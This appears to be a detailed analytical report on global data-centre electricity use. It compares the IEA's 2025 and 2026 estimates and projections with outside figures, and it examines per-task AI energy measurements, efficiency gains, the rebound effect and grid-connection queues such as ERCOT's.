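The three figures in the last column measure different things, so they are not rival estimates of consumption in 2025. Epoch AI's 30 GW is a ceiling, because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at once. It is also a figure for the end of the year, and the stock of chips grew fast during 2025. If capacity doubled over the year to reach 30 GW, it averaged about 22 GW, and the IEA's 16 GW would mean that the equipment ran at a little over 70% of full power. That is high compared with the IEA's average of 48%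 for all data centres, but plausible because owners want to keep such expensive machines busy. De Vries-Gao's 23 GW is also a level that AI might reach, not an average over the year, so the corresponding 201 TWh is probably too high for 2025 as a whole.

The IEA's figure for electricity use by AI-focused data centres is therefore compatible with outside estimates based on chip production and sales. Its 50% growth rate is harder to reconcile with outside work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity, measured by the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip, tripled in 2025. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates the improvement at roughly 40% a year. If the whole stock of chips became that much more efficient, the power needed to run it roughly doubled (3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.1).

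A doubling of capacity and a 50% rise in electricity use can both be right. Buyers may take months to install and switch on new chips, which would delay some of the growth in electricity use until 2026. The IEA's category may also include a lot of older or non-AI equipment whose electricity use hardly changed. If that equipment explains much of the gap, AI's own electricity use grew by more than 50% in 2025, from a base smaller than 95 TWh.

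## How 2025 compared with the IEA's 2025 projections

Spencer and Singh write that the 17% growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 was "in line with IEA projections". Those projections, from April 2025, did not include a figure for 2025, so readers can check the claim only by working out what the projections implied for that year.

### What the IEA projected in April 2025

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. In its Base Case, the central one of four scenarios, use grows by an average of around 15% a year to about 945 TWh in 2030. Growth averaged 3% a year between 2005 and 2015 and 10% a year between 2015 and 2024.

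For its Base Case, the IEA relied on industry forecasts of server shipments. It projected that the number of servers in use would rise by more than 60% by 2030, with about a third of that increase coming from operators keeping servers for longer. Power per server would also rise, because more servers would contain eight accelerators and draw over 10 kilowatts each. Installed capacity would grow from 97 to 226 GW, while average PUE would fall from 1.41 to 1.29, saving around 90 TWh. Electricity use by "AI-optimised" data centres would more than quadruple by 2030.

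The annex tables go straight from 2024 to 2030. The IEA plotted the years in between on a chart, *Global data centre electricity consumption by sensitivity case, 2020-2035* (2025), but the data are not available for download, according to a note on the chart's web page.

### The world total

The simplest assumption is that use grows at the same rate every year:

- annual growth: (945 ÷ 415)^(1/6) = 1.147, or 14.7%
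- use in 2025: 415 × 1.147 = 476 TWh.

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, which is 9 TWh, or 2%, more than its 2025 projections implied. To reach 945 TWh in 2030, use now has to grow by 14.3% a year, slightly less than those projections required.

The Base Case may not follow a constant growth rate, though. If use rose by about 88 TWh every year instead, it would have reached 503 TWh in 2025, and the estimate would be 4% below that. Either way the gap is small, so "in line" fairly describes the total.

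Data centres' electricity use in 2025 was fairly easy to project. It grew by 15% in 2024, and assuming the same growth for 2025 would have given about 480 TWh, which is closer to the IEA's estimate for 2025 than the 476 TWh above.

The four scenarios are also hard to tell apart after one year. At constant growth rates, the 2025 report's Headwinds Case (slower uptake of AI and more delays) implies 450 TWh in 2025, the High Efficiency Case 463 TWh and the Lift-Off Case (faster uptake) about 500 TWh. The estimate of 485 TWh is closest to the Base Case, but the scenarios span only about 50 TWh, and estimates of actual use in 2025 differ by several times that amount.

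### Regions and types of data centre

The last column below shows the yearly growth that would take each region from its 2025 estimate to the 2030 level that the IEA projected in April 2025. The figures for the rest of Asia Pacific and the rest of the world are differences between published totals.

| TWh | 2024 | 2030, projected | 2025 at constant growth | 2025, IEA estimate | Growth needed per year to 2030 |
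|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 426 | 211 | 224 | 14% |
| China | 102 | 277 | 120 | 117 | 19% |
| Rest of Asia Pacific | 48 | 101 | 54 | 56 | 13% |
| Europe | 68 | 113 | 74 | 72 | 9% |
| Rest of the world | 15 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 13% |
| World | 416 | 946 | 477 | 485 | 14% |

US data-centre electricity use in 2025 was 13 TWh above its constant-growth path, while use in the rest of the world was about 5 TWh below. The world total was close to its path partly because the shortfall elsewhere offset some of the US excess.

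The IEA left its 2030 figures for the largest regions almost unchanged in April 2026, so the growth rates needed to reach them have changed. American growth can now slow from 22% in 2025 to 14% a year, but Chinese growth has to rise from 15% to 19% a year, and European growth from 6% to 9%. That may be difficult for China. Spencer and Singh report that senior officials there have warned against overinvestment in data centres and that developers have recently cancelled many projects. But China's shortfall in 2025 was only 3 TWh, far too small to read much into given the "substantial data gaps" in the Chinese figures that the IEA acknowledged in 2025.

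Hyperscale data centres were furthest ahead, using 200 TWh compared with 190 TWh at constant growth. Colocation was slightly ahead (170 against 167 TWh) and enterprise slightly behind (115 against 119 TWh). Enterprise use grew by 8% in 2025 and would need to grow by 13% a year to reach its 2030 figure, a high rate for a type that has been losing share to the other two.

### AI-focused and conventional use

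For AI-focused data centres, the comparison has to rest on the inferred levels of about 95 TWh in 2024 and 142 TWh in 2025.

The 2025 report offers some support for the first of these. It estimated that accelerated servers used 15% of data centres' electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh for the servers alone. Multiplying by the average PUE of 1.41 to include cooling and other overhead gives 88 TWh, and the network equipment linking these servers would add a little more. The total is close to 95 TWh, which also supports reading the IEA's "AI-focused" figures as a split by type of server.

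AI-focused electricity use would have to grow by an average of 30% a year to rise from 95 TWh in 2024 to the 465 TWh now projected for 2030. In April 2025, the IEA projected the same growth rate for accelerated servers. At that rate, AI-focused use would have reached about 124 TWh in 2025, so the inferred 142 TWh is some 15% higher. After 50% growth in 2025, use would need to grow by about 27% a year to reach 465 TWh in 2030.

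Conventional use grew by about 7% in 2025, matching the average annual rate required from 2024 to reach the 2030 projection. The match is partly circular because the 2025 level was calculated backwards from that projection. This affects the AI figures less because the IEA published the 50% growth rate separately.

AI-focused use probably grew faster in 2025 than the earlier projection implied, even though total use was close to the projection. In 2025 the IEA projected that AI-focused use would "more than quadruple" by 2030, and in 2026 that it would more than triple. The two projections are consistent because the later one starts from 2025 instead of 2024. AI-focused use rose by 50% in 2025, so reaching 3.3 times the 2025 level by 2030 would bring it to 4.9 times the 2024 level.

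### Why the match is weak evidence

The 485 TWh estimate for 2025 comes from the same kind of shipment model as the projection. If the model overestimates how much power servers draw or how long they stay in use, the 2024 estimate, the 2025 estimate and the projection will all be too high, and comparing them will not reveal the error. The comparison can mainly show whether the number and type of servers shipped differed from the forecasts, and only if the IEA replaced those forecasts with actual shipments.

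It is not clear how far the IEA updated its projections for the 2026 report. The annexes of the 2025 and 2026 reports cite the same IDC forecast of 2025 shipments, and their world totals for data-centre electricity use in 2023, 2024 and 2030 differ by no more than 1 TWh. Both project 226 GW of installed capacity in 2030 and an average PUE of 1.29.

The 485 TWh figure may largely be the value the Base Case already contained for 2025, which would make the agreement almost automatic. But Spencer and Singh describe the Base Case as updated, and they used newer data from Omdia. They also cut the Lift-Off Case for 2030 from 1,264 to 1,008 TWh, so they did not simply reprint the old tables. The new evidence may have left the central projection unchanged.

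Metered electricity use would provide a better check. In its 2025 report, the IEA compared its estimate for 2023 with a total built up from company-level data and found that careful use of several sources gave broadly similar results. Repeating this comparison for 2025 would be useful. In the IEA's model, hyperscale and colocation use together grew by 19% in 2025, from 310 to 370 TWh. At that rate, combined use by Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would have risen from about 110 to 131 TWh. A much lower total for these companies would be hard to reconcile with the model, because they account for so much of the investment. A higher total would be easier to explain, since they may have gained market share.

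Grid data would also help check the IEA's estimates. Metered electricity use by Ireland's data centres rose by 10% in 2025, while the IEA estimates growth of 6% for Europe as a whole. Both rates can be right, because Ireland accounts for only about a tenth of European use. Metered sales to data centres in the American states where they cluster would be a more useful test, because most of the world's growth was in the United States.

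Until such data appear, the main outside support for the IEA's growth rate is that other organisations estimate similar ones.

### 945 or 950 TWh

Some readers thought the April 2026 report had slightly raised the IEA's projection. A peer reviewer of the 2025 report wrote in a newsletter post, *The IEA Weighs in*, that the IEA had raised its figure "marginally to 950 TWh" from 945, and saw this as a sign that demand remained strong.

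The apparent increase of 5 TWh is only rounding. Spencer and Singh write "around 950 TWh" in the text, but their annex has 945 TWh. The annex of the 2025 report had 946 TWh, so the projection in the tables fell by 1 TWh. Even a real increase of 5 TWh, which is less than data centres used in four days in 2025, would be insignificant for a projection this uncertain.

The IEA seems to have made a larger revision in November 2026. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects data centres' electricity use to reach about 1,000 TWh. If that figure is also for 2030, use would have to grow by 15.6% a year from 2025, rather than 14.3%.

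### Earlier forecasts

The IEA's previous forecast has not held up as well. In *Electricity 2024*, an annual report on electricity markets, the IEA (2024) estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used 460 TWh in 2022. It expected them to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh.

These totals include cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA's later data-centre figures leave out, so comparing 460 TWh for 2022 with 415 TWh for 2024 could wrongly suggest that data centres' use fell. Data Center Frontier's *IEA Study Sees AI, Cryptocurrency Doubling Data Center Energy Consumption by 2026* puts mining at about 110 TWh in 2022 and around 160 TWh in 2026. Subtracting mining leaves 350 TWh for data centres in 2022 and about 640 TWh in 2026.

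Steady growth between those two points would have brought data-centre electricity use to about 550 TWh in 2025, 13% above the IEA's current estimate. Use would have to rise by 32% in 2026 to reach 640 TWh, almost twice the 2025 growth rate, so the base case was probably too high. The outcome should still fall within the published range, but that range was wide, with its top 70% above its bottom.

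Press coverage leaned towards the upper end. Data Center Dynamics, in *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026*, and Data Center Frontier both put a doubling in their headlines, although the base case was a rise of about 75%. Data Center Dynamics did say that the figure of more than 1,000 TWh was a worst case.

The 2024 forecast also portrayed data centres as less efficient than the IEA's current estimates do. It attributed 40% of their electricity use to computing, 40% to cooling and 20% to other IT equipment. If all IT equipment therefore used 60%, total electricity use was 1.67 times IT use (a PUE of 1.67), compared with the average of 1.41 that the IEA now gives for 2024. The IEA built a new global model for its 2025 report, so the 2024 forecast's error is better evidence about the older method than about the projections to 2030.

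Between the two reports, the IEA published a forecast that excluded cryptocurrencies. *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA* (Spencer Jones, 2024) reports that the agency's mid-year update put data centres at 1% to 1.3% of world electricity demand in 2022 and 1.5% to 3% in 2026. The share was already about 1.7% in 2025, so this forecast will probably prove correct, but mainly because its range is so wide. The upper end, 3%, is roughly the share that the IEA now expects in 2030.

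## Electricity used per AI task, and why total use still rises

The IEA bases its projections on the number of servers that companies buy, which depends partly on how much computing each AI task needs. Simple text answers now need very little, while reasoning, video and agents need far more. Spencer and Singh devote a chapter to whether better efficiency can keep up with these heavier tasks.

The electricity used by a single AI task is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour, and a 10-watt LED bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes.

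### A text prompt

Google has published the best-documented figure. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that run the Gemini assistant and divided their electricity use by the number of prompts. They arrived at 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025:

- accelerators: 0.14 Wh
- processors and memory in the same servers: 0.06 Wh
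- idle machines that Google keeps ready for peaks and failures: 0.02 Wh
- cooling and other building overhead: 0.02 Wh.

The figure leaves out training, networks outside the data centre and users' devices. Elsworth and colleagues would have reported 0.10 Wh if they had counted only the active accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres, as many benchmarks in effect do.

To find this median, Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, rather than ranking individual prompts. They then took the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They avoided an overall mean because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate Gemini's total energy use.

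OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated the figure or say whether it included idle machines and cooling.

Microsoft's researchers used a model instead of a meter. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy of a query as

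server power × (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server produces per second) × PUE.

A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips might draw 7.1 kW and produce 2,300 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for all its users together. A 300-token answer would then take up 0.13 seconds of the server's output and use 0.26 Wh, or 0.31 Wh with a PUE of 1.2. Oviedo and colleagues ran 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. For open models with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the median was 0.31 Wh per answer, and half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Spencer and Singh cite 0.34 Wh because they used an earlier version of the study, *Energy Use of AI Inference*.

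These figures agree well. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, compares five for ordinary answers from large chatbots, and all five are between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. However, only Google's was measured. Three others were modelled, and the fifth is Altman's. Oviedo and colleagues consider an often-quoted 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh outdated because it is based on the assumption that servers handle one request at a time.

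### The IEA's chart of model types

Spencer and Singh also chart electricity per task for five kinds of AI use, from 0.05 to 50 Wh. The values for text come from the AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* describes as a standardised benchmark for comparing models. The benchmark runs openly available models on the same type of GPU.

| Kind of use | Model | Wh per task | Basis |
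|---|---|---|---|
| Text, medium-sized model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning off | 0.05 | Benchmark |
| Text, large model | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.31 | Benchmark |
| Text with reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, reasoning on | 7.6 | Benchmark |
| Agent | The same DeepSeek model, reasoning off | 1.14 | IEA calculation |
| Agent with reasoning | The same DeepSeek model, reasoning on | 50 | IEA calculation |

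A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Fortune (2025) reports that the DeepSeek model in the benchmark used 50 Wh per 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on, which matches the chart's 0.05 and 7.6 Wh per prompt. The IEA estimated the figure for agents by scaling up the same model's electricity use to a task that calls the model four to six times in a row.

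Reasoning multiplied the DeepSeek model's electricity use by about 150, compared with an average of 30 across the benchmark, according to Fortune. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a 13-fold increase for long reasoning queries. The DeepSeek model's low electricity use with reasoning off may explain much of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size and family, used 1.72 Wh in an earlier round of the AI Energy Score, so the DeepSeek model probably gave very short answers with reasoning off.

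The benchmark also differs from commercial use in two ways that have opposite effects. It counts only GPUs, which lowers its figures by leaving out the rest of the server and the building. But it handles requests one at a time, which raises them by wasting much of a GPU's capacity. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that such tests overstate electricity use per query by 4 to 20 times, and they make the same criticism of estimates in the IEA's 2025 report. They all work for Microsoft, which benefits from low figures. However, results from ML.ENERGY, an academic benchmark that imitates commercial conditions, support their criticism. It measured 0.04 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 1.01 Wh in the AI Energy Score after an adjustment for number format.

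### Reasoning, video and agents

Newer measurements cover heavier tasks. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a version of the benchmark with reasoning problems and Nvidia's B200 chips. In its results, cited by Oviedo and colleagues, the GPUs alone used a median of 7.45 Wh per problem when running the full-size DeepSeek-R1, whose answers averaged over 11,000 tokens.

Bahi adjusts published estimates so they all cover the whole server and the building's overhead, but not idle machines. The table gives his central values.

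| Task | Wh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

The video figure is the median of only three estimates, all for open models, and the highest is 220 times the lowest. Electricity use depends on the video's length, its resolution and the model used, so no single number can represent "a video". Bahi found no company that had published measurements for its own leading video or agent systems.

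The 150 Wh for an agent comes from one heavy user, Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He typed 1,138 instructions, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were text that the agent had already processed and re-read at each step, and only 0.4% were new output. Hausfather estimates that this use took about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per instruction.

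Anthropic doesn't publish its electricity use per token, so Hausfather borrowed conversion factors from other analysts. The largest unknown is the energy needed to re-read old text. He assumed this was 10% of the energy for new text, in line with Anthropic's prices, and also tested 1% and 25%. His typical session used 600 Wh, while *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 41 Wh. The difference is mainly due to the amount of work given to the agents. Hausfather's session involved around ten million tokens and Couch's about 592,000, so both used 60 to 70 Wh per million tokens.

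Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power of a whole server while an agent worked on 50 software problems. Each problem took about 830 Wh, even though the model was fairly small (27 billion parameters). The GPUs accounted for only 56% of the server's power. They were mostly idle while the agent ran tests and other commands, but the rest of the server kept drawing power. This measurement is more direct than Hausfather's estimate, but it is less representative of commercial services because the server worked on one task at a time.

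An agent's set-up also affects how much energy it uses. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares set-ups of increasing complexity on software tasks and finds that energy use generally rises with complexity. The simplest set-up used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the most complex never used the least. The IEA's 50 Wh is a reasonable figure for a modest agent with reasoning, but coding agents can use several times as much.

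### Ten billion queries a day

Spencer and Singh use the per-query figures to work out what chatbots would use at very large scale. They assume 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of web searches worldwide and four times the 2.5 billion prompts that ChatGPT reportedly handled each day in mid-2025. They allow 1 Wh per query, about three times the published figures, to cover some heavier work:

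- per day: 10 billion × 1 Wh = 10 GWh
- per year: 10 GWh × 365 = 3.65 TWh
- share of data centres' electricity use: 3.65 ÷ 485 = 0.75%.

The allowance of 1 Wh per query leaves less margin than it seems to. When Oviedo and colleagues simulated a billion ordinary text queries, the total was 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh per query, more than twice their median. Long answers raise the average, and the researchers added 31% for networking, spare machines and uneven demand over the day. When long reasoning queries made up 10% of the total, the average rose to 1.7 Wh. At that average, ten billion queries a day would use 6.2 TWh a year, only 1.3% of what data centres used in 2025.

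Agent tasks would use far more electricity. Ten billion a day at 150 Wh each would use about 550 TWh a year, more than all data centres used in 2025. Nobody has reported use on that scale, but about 2.6 billion such tasks a day would match the estimated 142 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, which was inferred earlier from the IEA's figures.

### What the planned capacity is for

The 3.65 TWh in the IEA's example equals an average draw of 0.42 GW, while leading AI companies are each seeking tens of gigawatts of new capacity. Spencer and Singh conclude that most of this capacity must be for something other than text queries, such as training, video, agents or business uses that published figures don't cover. No company that has published per-query figures has said how it will divide its future capacity between these uses.

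OpenAI's figures present the same puzzle. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, 2.5 billion prompts a day would draw an average of 35 MW. OpenAI already had about 0.6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2024, so ChatGPT's prompts would use only about 6% of it. The rest presumably went to training, research, spare capacity and developers who pay to use OpenAI's models. Altman's figure may also leave out some of the electricity ChatGPT needs.

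Spending data give a partial answer for one company. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60 to 40 split. Spencer and Singh, however, write that AI's energy use has shifted decisively to inference. Both can be true because companies such as Anthropic devote a far larger share of their computing to training than most users of AI chips do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

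Estimates of how the whole industry's electricity use divides between training and inference are weak. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts inference at 60% to 70% of AI's electricity use in 2024, but also projects that it will reach about two-thirds by 2026, which would be hardly any change. Oviedo and colleagues argue that training and the speed and concentration of construction put more strain on grids than inference does. Without a breakdown from the companies, grid planners can't tell how much of the new demand depends on the public's use of AI and how much on the companies' own research plans.

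### Where the efficiency gains come from

Better algorithms have brought some of the largest gains. Spencer and Singh cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

The research concerned training, but estimates for inference are similar. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the price of reaching fixed scores on AI tests. It covered only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. This estimate is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for one of the tests, a set of graduate-level science questions.

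Some of these gains come from smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Others come from "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each token.

Operators can also run the same model more efficiently, most importantly by batching, which means handling many requests at once. A GPU reads the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and with batching one reading serves every request in the batch. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 to 16 requests a second, its power draw rose by 16% but it produced 3.7 times as many tokens, so electricity use per token fell by more than two-thirds.

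Caching avoids repeated work by storing intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Lower-precision numbers save memory and computing. A parameter stored in 8 bits, for example, takes half the space of one stored in 16. Oviedo and colleagues cite tests in which this change raised an H100's output by 1.4 to 2.4 times. They estimate that improvements to models, operation and hardware that are already in use or close to it could together cut electricity use per query by 8 to 20 times. This gain would come once, over the next generation of equipment and models, rather than every year.

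Chips improve more slowly. According to Spencer and Singh, the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by about 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, and progress is gradually slowing. These are rated figures for new chips, and the average chip in use is older.

Buildings offer the least room for savings. Cutting a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity, but only once, and Spencer and Singh note that a building's PUE is largely fixed by its design. The best new sites are already at about 1.1, where removing all overhead would save only 9%. In the Base Case, the world average PUE falls from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030, a saving of 6.5%.

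### Does energy per task fall tenfold every year?

In its executive summary, the IEA states that energy use per AI task has fallen by "at least an order of magnitude annually in recent years". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The rates that Spencer and Singh give for algorithms and chips don't add up to that:

2.8 (algorithms) × 1.35 (chips) = 3.8.

Better buildings improve efficiency by about 1% a year. To reach a tenfold gain, operators would have to find a further 2.6-fold improvement every year from batching, caching and lower precision. They can do this for a time, but an operator that already runs full batches can't repeat that gain. Some of the gains also overlap. For example, part of the latest chips' advantage comes from using lower-precision numbers, so counting both in full would overstate the total.

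A tenfold yearly fall is closer to what has happened to prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by 5 to 10 times a year, and *Photons = Tokens* cites an estimate of a tenfold fall. But prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins or chips become cheaper to buy, and neither saves electricity.

Google's figures are the strongest evidence for the IEA's claim. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to changes in the models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. But the starting point was high, since a 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies about 8 Wh in 2024, more than twice even the outdated 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT.

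The way Google calculates its median can also exaggerate a change. Suppose a service has a large model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls from 5 to 0.2 Wh, a factor of 25, while the average falls only from 2.84 to 2.36 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues don't say how much a shift like this contributed, but they list smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the reasons for the improvement.

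The evidence supports a fall of roughly three- to fourfold a year in the electricity used for a task of fixed difficulty, with larger drops when a company replaces an inefficient model or runs more work on idle machines. The IEA's figure of a tenfold fall applies to some products in some years.

### Why the total still rises

Total electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy each one needs. The number of tasks has grown with the user base, which tripled in a year at the major providers, and the tasks themselves have become more energy-intensive.

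Reasoning increases energy use almost in proportion to the number of tokens the model generates. When Luo and colleagues turned on reasoning, their model generated 75% more tokens on competition mathematics problems and 21% more on an easier set, while energy per token changed by less than 1%. These increases are far smaller than the 30-fold average in the AI Energy Score, perhaps because the model already wrote long solutions without reasoning.

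A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, which limits use. Agents remove that limit because they can keep working without anyone waiting for the result, and one person can run several at once. On Hausfather's heaviest day of use, agents running in parallel used an estimated 11 kWh, more than a third of what an average American home uses in a day.

Customers also tend to move to the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that although older capabilities became cheaper, the price of running leading models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Spencer and Singh add that competition leads companies to offer more powerful models than many tasks need.

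In the following example, the numbers of tasks are invented, but the starting values for energy per task are close to the estimates above. For every type of task, energy per task falls to a quarter of its starting value in a year.

| Task | Wh per task, year 1 | Wh per task, year 2 | Million tasks a day, year 1 | Million tasks a day, year 2 | GWh a day, year 1 | GWh a day, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
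| Chat answer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Agent task | 160 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| All | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3,210 | 7,100 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

Total electricity use rises by 56%. The electricity used for chat halves, but the increase from agents is larger than this saving, even though agents account for less than 2% of tasks in the second year. Average use per task falls by only 30% because a larger share of tasks is energy-intensive.

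### Rebound

Greater efficiency can increase total energy use. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption by making steam power worthwhile for more purposes. Economists call this extra use a rebound. When the rebound is larger than the original saving, they call it the Jevons paradox. If the electricity used per AI task falls to a tenth, total use rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks, or more demanding ones.

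Spencer and Singh believe this is happening with AI. *Photons = Tokens* goes further, arguing that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, but it doesn't measure that response. Hausfather points out that AI chips have become about 150 times more efficient since 2016 without any fall in AI's energy use. Demand has therefore grown faster than efficiency, but efficiency didn't necessarily cause that growth, since better models and heavy investment would have attracted users anyway.

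Cheaper computing has made possible some uses of AI, such as agents, that would otherwise hardly exist. Hausfather's eight weeks of work with agents used 170 kWh, but would have needed about 950 kWh on hardware from 2020. Each of his instructions involved 2.9 million tokens on average, which few people would have paid for at the prices of a few years ago.

Between 2005 and 2015, however, data centres' worldwide electricity use grew slowly while internet use soared, because efficiency gains offset most of the extra demand. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, when data centres' share in fact peaked at around 2%. Efficiency gains have offset less of the extra demand since 2015. Oviedo and colleagues expect them to offset most of it again, but accept that total use could rise if greater efficiency leads people to use AI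 more.

The size of the rebound probably depends on what kind of efficiency improves. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or at least $4,000 a year even when spread over ten years. A kilowatt of continuous electricity costs about $900 a year at 10 cents per kWh. Better cooling saves only electricity, so it hardly changes the price of an AI task and should cause little rebound. A better algorithm also reduces the number of chips each task needs, so it can lower the price much more.

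While chips are scarce, a company that makes its models more efficient is likely to use the spare capacity for other work rather than switch it off. It then gets more done with about the same amount of electricity. Efficiency lowers total use only if companies run fewer servers than they otherwise would. The IEA's High Efficiency Case assumes that they will, because it combines more efficient AI with the same demand for AI services as the Base Case. It therefore leaves out any extra demand that greater efficiency might create, known as the rebound effect.

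## What limits how fast data centres can be built and powered

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but getting power and chips for it often takes longer. Growth in electricity use therefore depends on supply chains and approvals as well as demand for AI. The IEA said in its April 2026 press release that supplies of turbines, transformers and advanced chips had tightened over the previous year.

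The waiting times below are from Spencer and Singh and describe early 2026, except the one for transmission lines, which the IEA gave in April 2025.

| What a project needs | Typical wait | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places | Backlogs of studies and grid upgrades |
| New transmission line | Four to eight years in advanced economies | Slow planning and construction |
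| Gas turbine | About five years | Orders far above manufacturing capacity |
| Transformer | Two to three years | Demand from grids and industry as well as data centres |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 | AI chips need much more of it, and a new factory takes about two years |

A project can face several of these constraints at once, so the longest wait usually determines when it opens. A slow grid connection delays one site, and the developer may be able to build elsewhere, whereas a memory shortage limits how many AI servers the whole world can add.

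### Grid connections

A data centre of several hundred megawatts can overload lines and substations that were adequate for existing customers. Before agreeing to a connection, the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the extra load and which upgrades it would need. A new transmission line alone can take most of a decade. New power plants go through similar studies, so both add to the same backlog.

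In April 2025 the IEA estimated that grid strain put around 20% of planned data-centre projects at risk of delay. Requests for grid connections have since grown much faster than grids. In Alberta, Canada, where the government had been trying to attract data centres, developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator responded by temporarily capping connections at 1.2 GW.

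### The queue in Texas

Texas has some of the clearest data on connection requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, tracks requests from "large loads", mainly data centres. The first three figures below are from Spencer and Singh.

| Date | Large-load requests |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| April 2025 | 130 GW |
| January 2026 | Over 230 GW |
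| April 2026 | About 410 GW |
| Late May 2026 | 438 GW |
| August 2026 | 474 GW |

The highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded, from all customers together, is 85 GW.

The April figure comes from Billo (2026), *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, a paper for ERCOT's board. The paper also reports 198 new requests in the first quarter. If those requests account for the whole rise since January, they averaged close to 1 GW each. The May figure comes from New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, and the August figure comes from Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Data centres made up about 90% of the August figure.

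The Texas requests total roughly 427 GW of data centres. The world had 114 GW of installed data-centre capacity in 2025, and the IEA's Base Case adds another 112 GW by 2030. Developers can build only a fraction of the requested capacity, even though some of the requests run to 2033.

ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026, as broken down in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, gives a better idea of how far the projects had progressed:

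| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

For many requests in the first row, ERCOT knew only the amount of power, the timing and the rough location. Some had no confirmed connection point, according to New Project Media.

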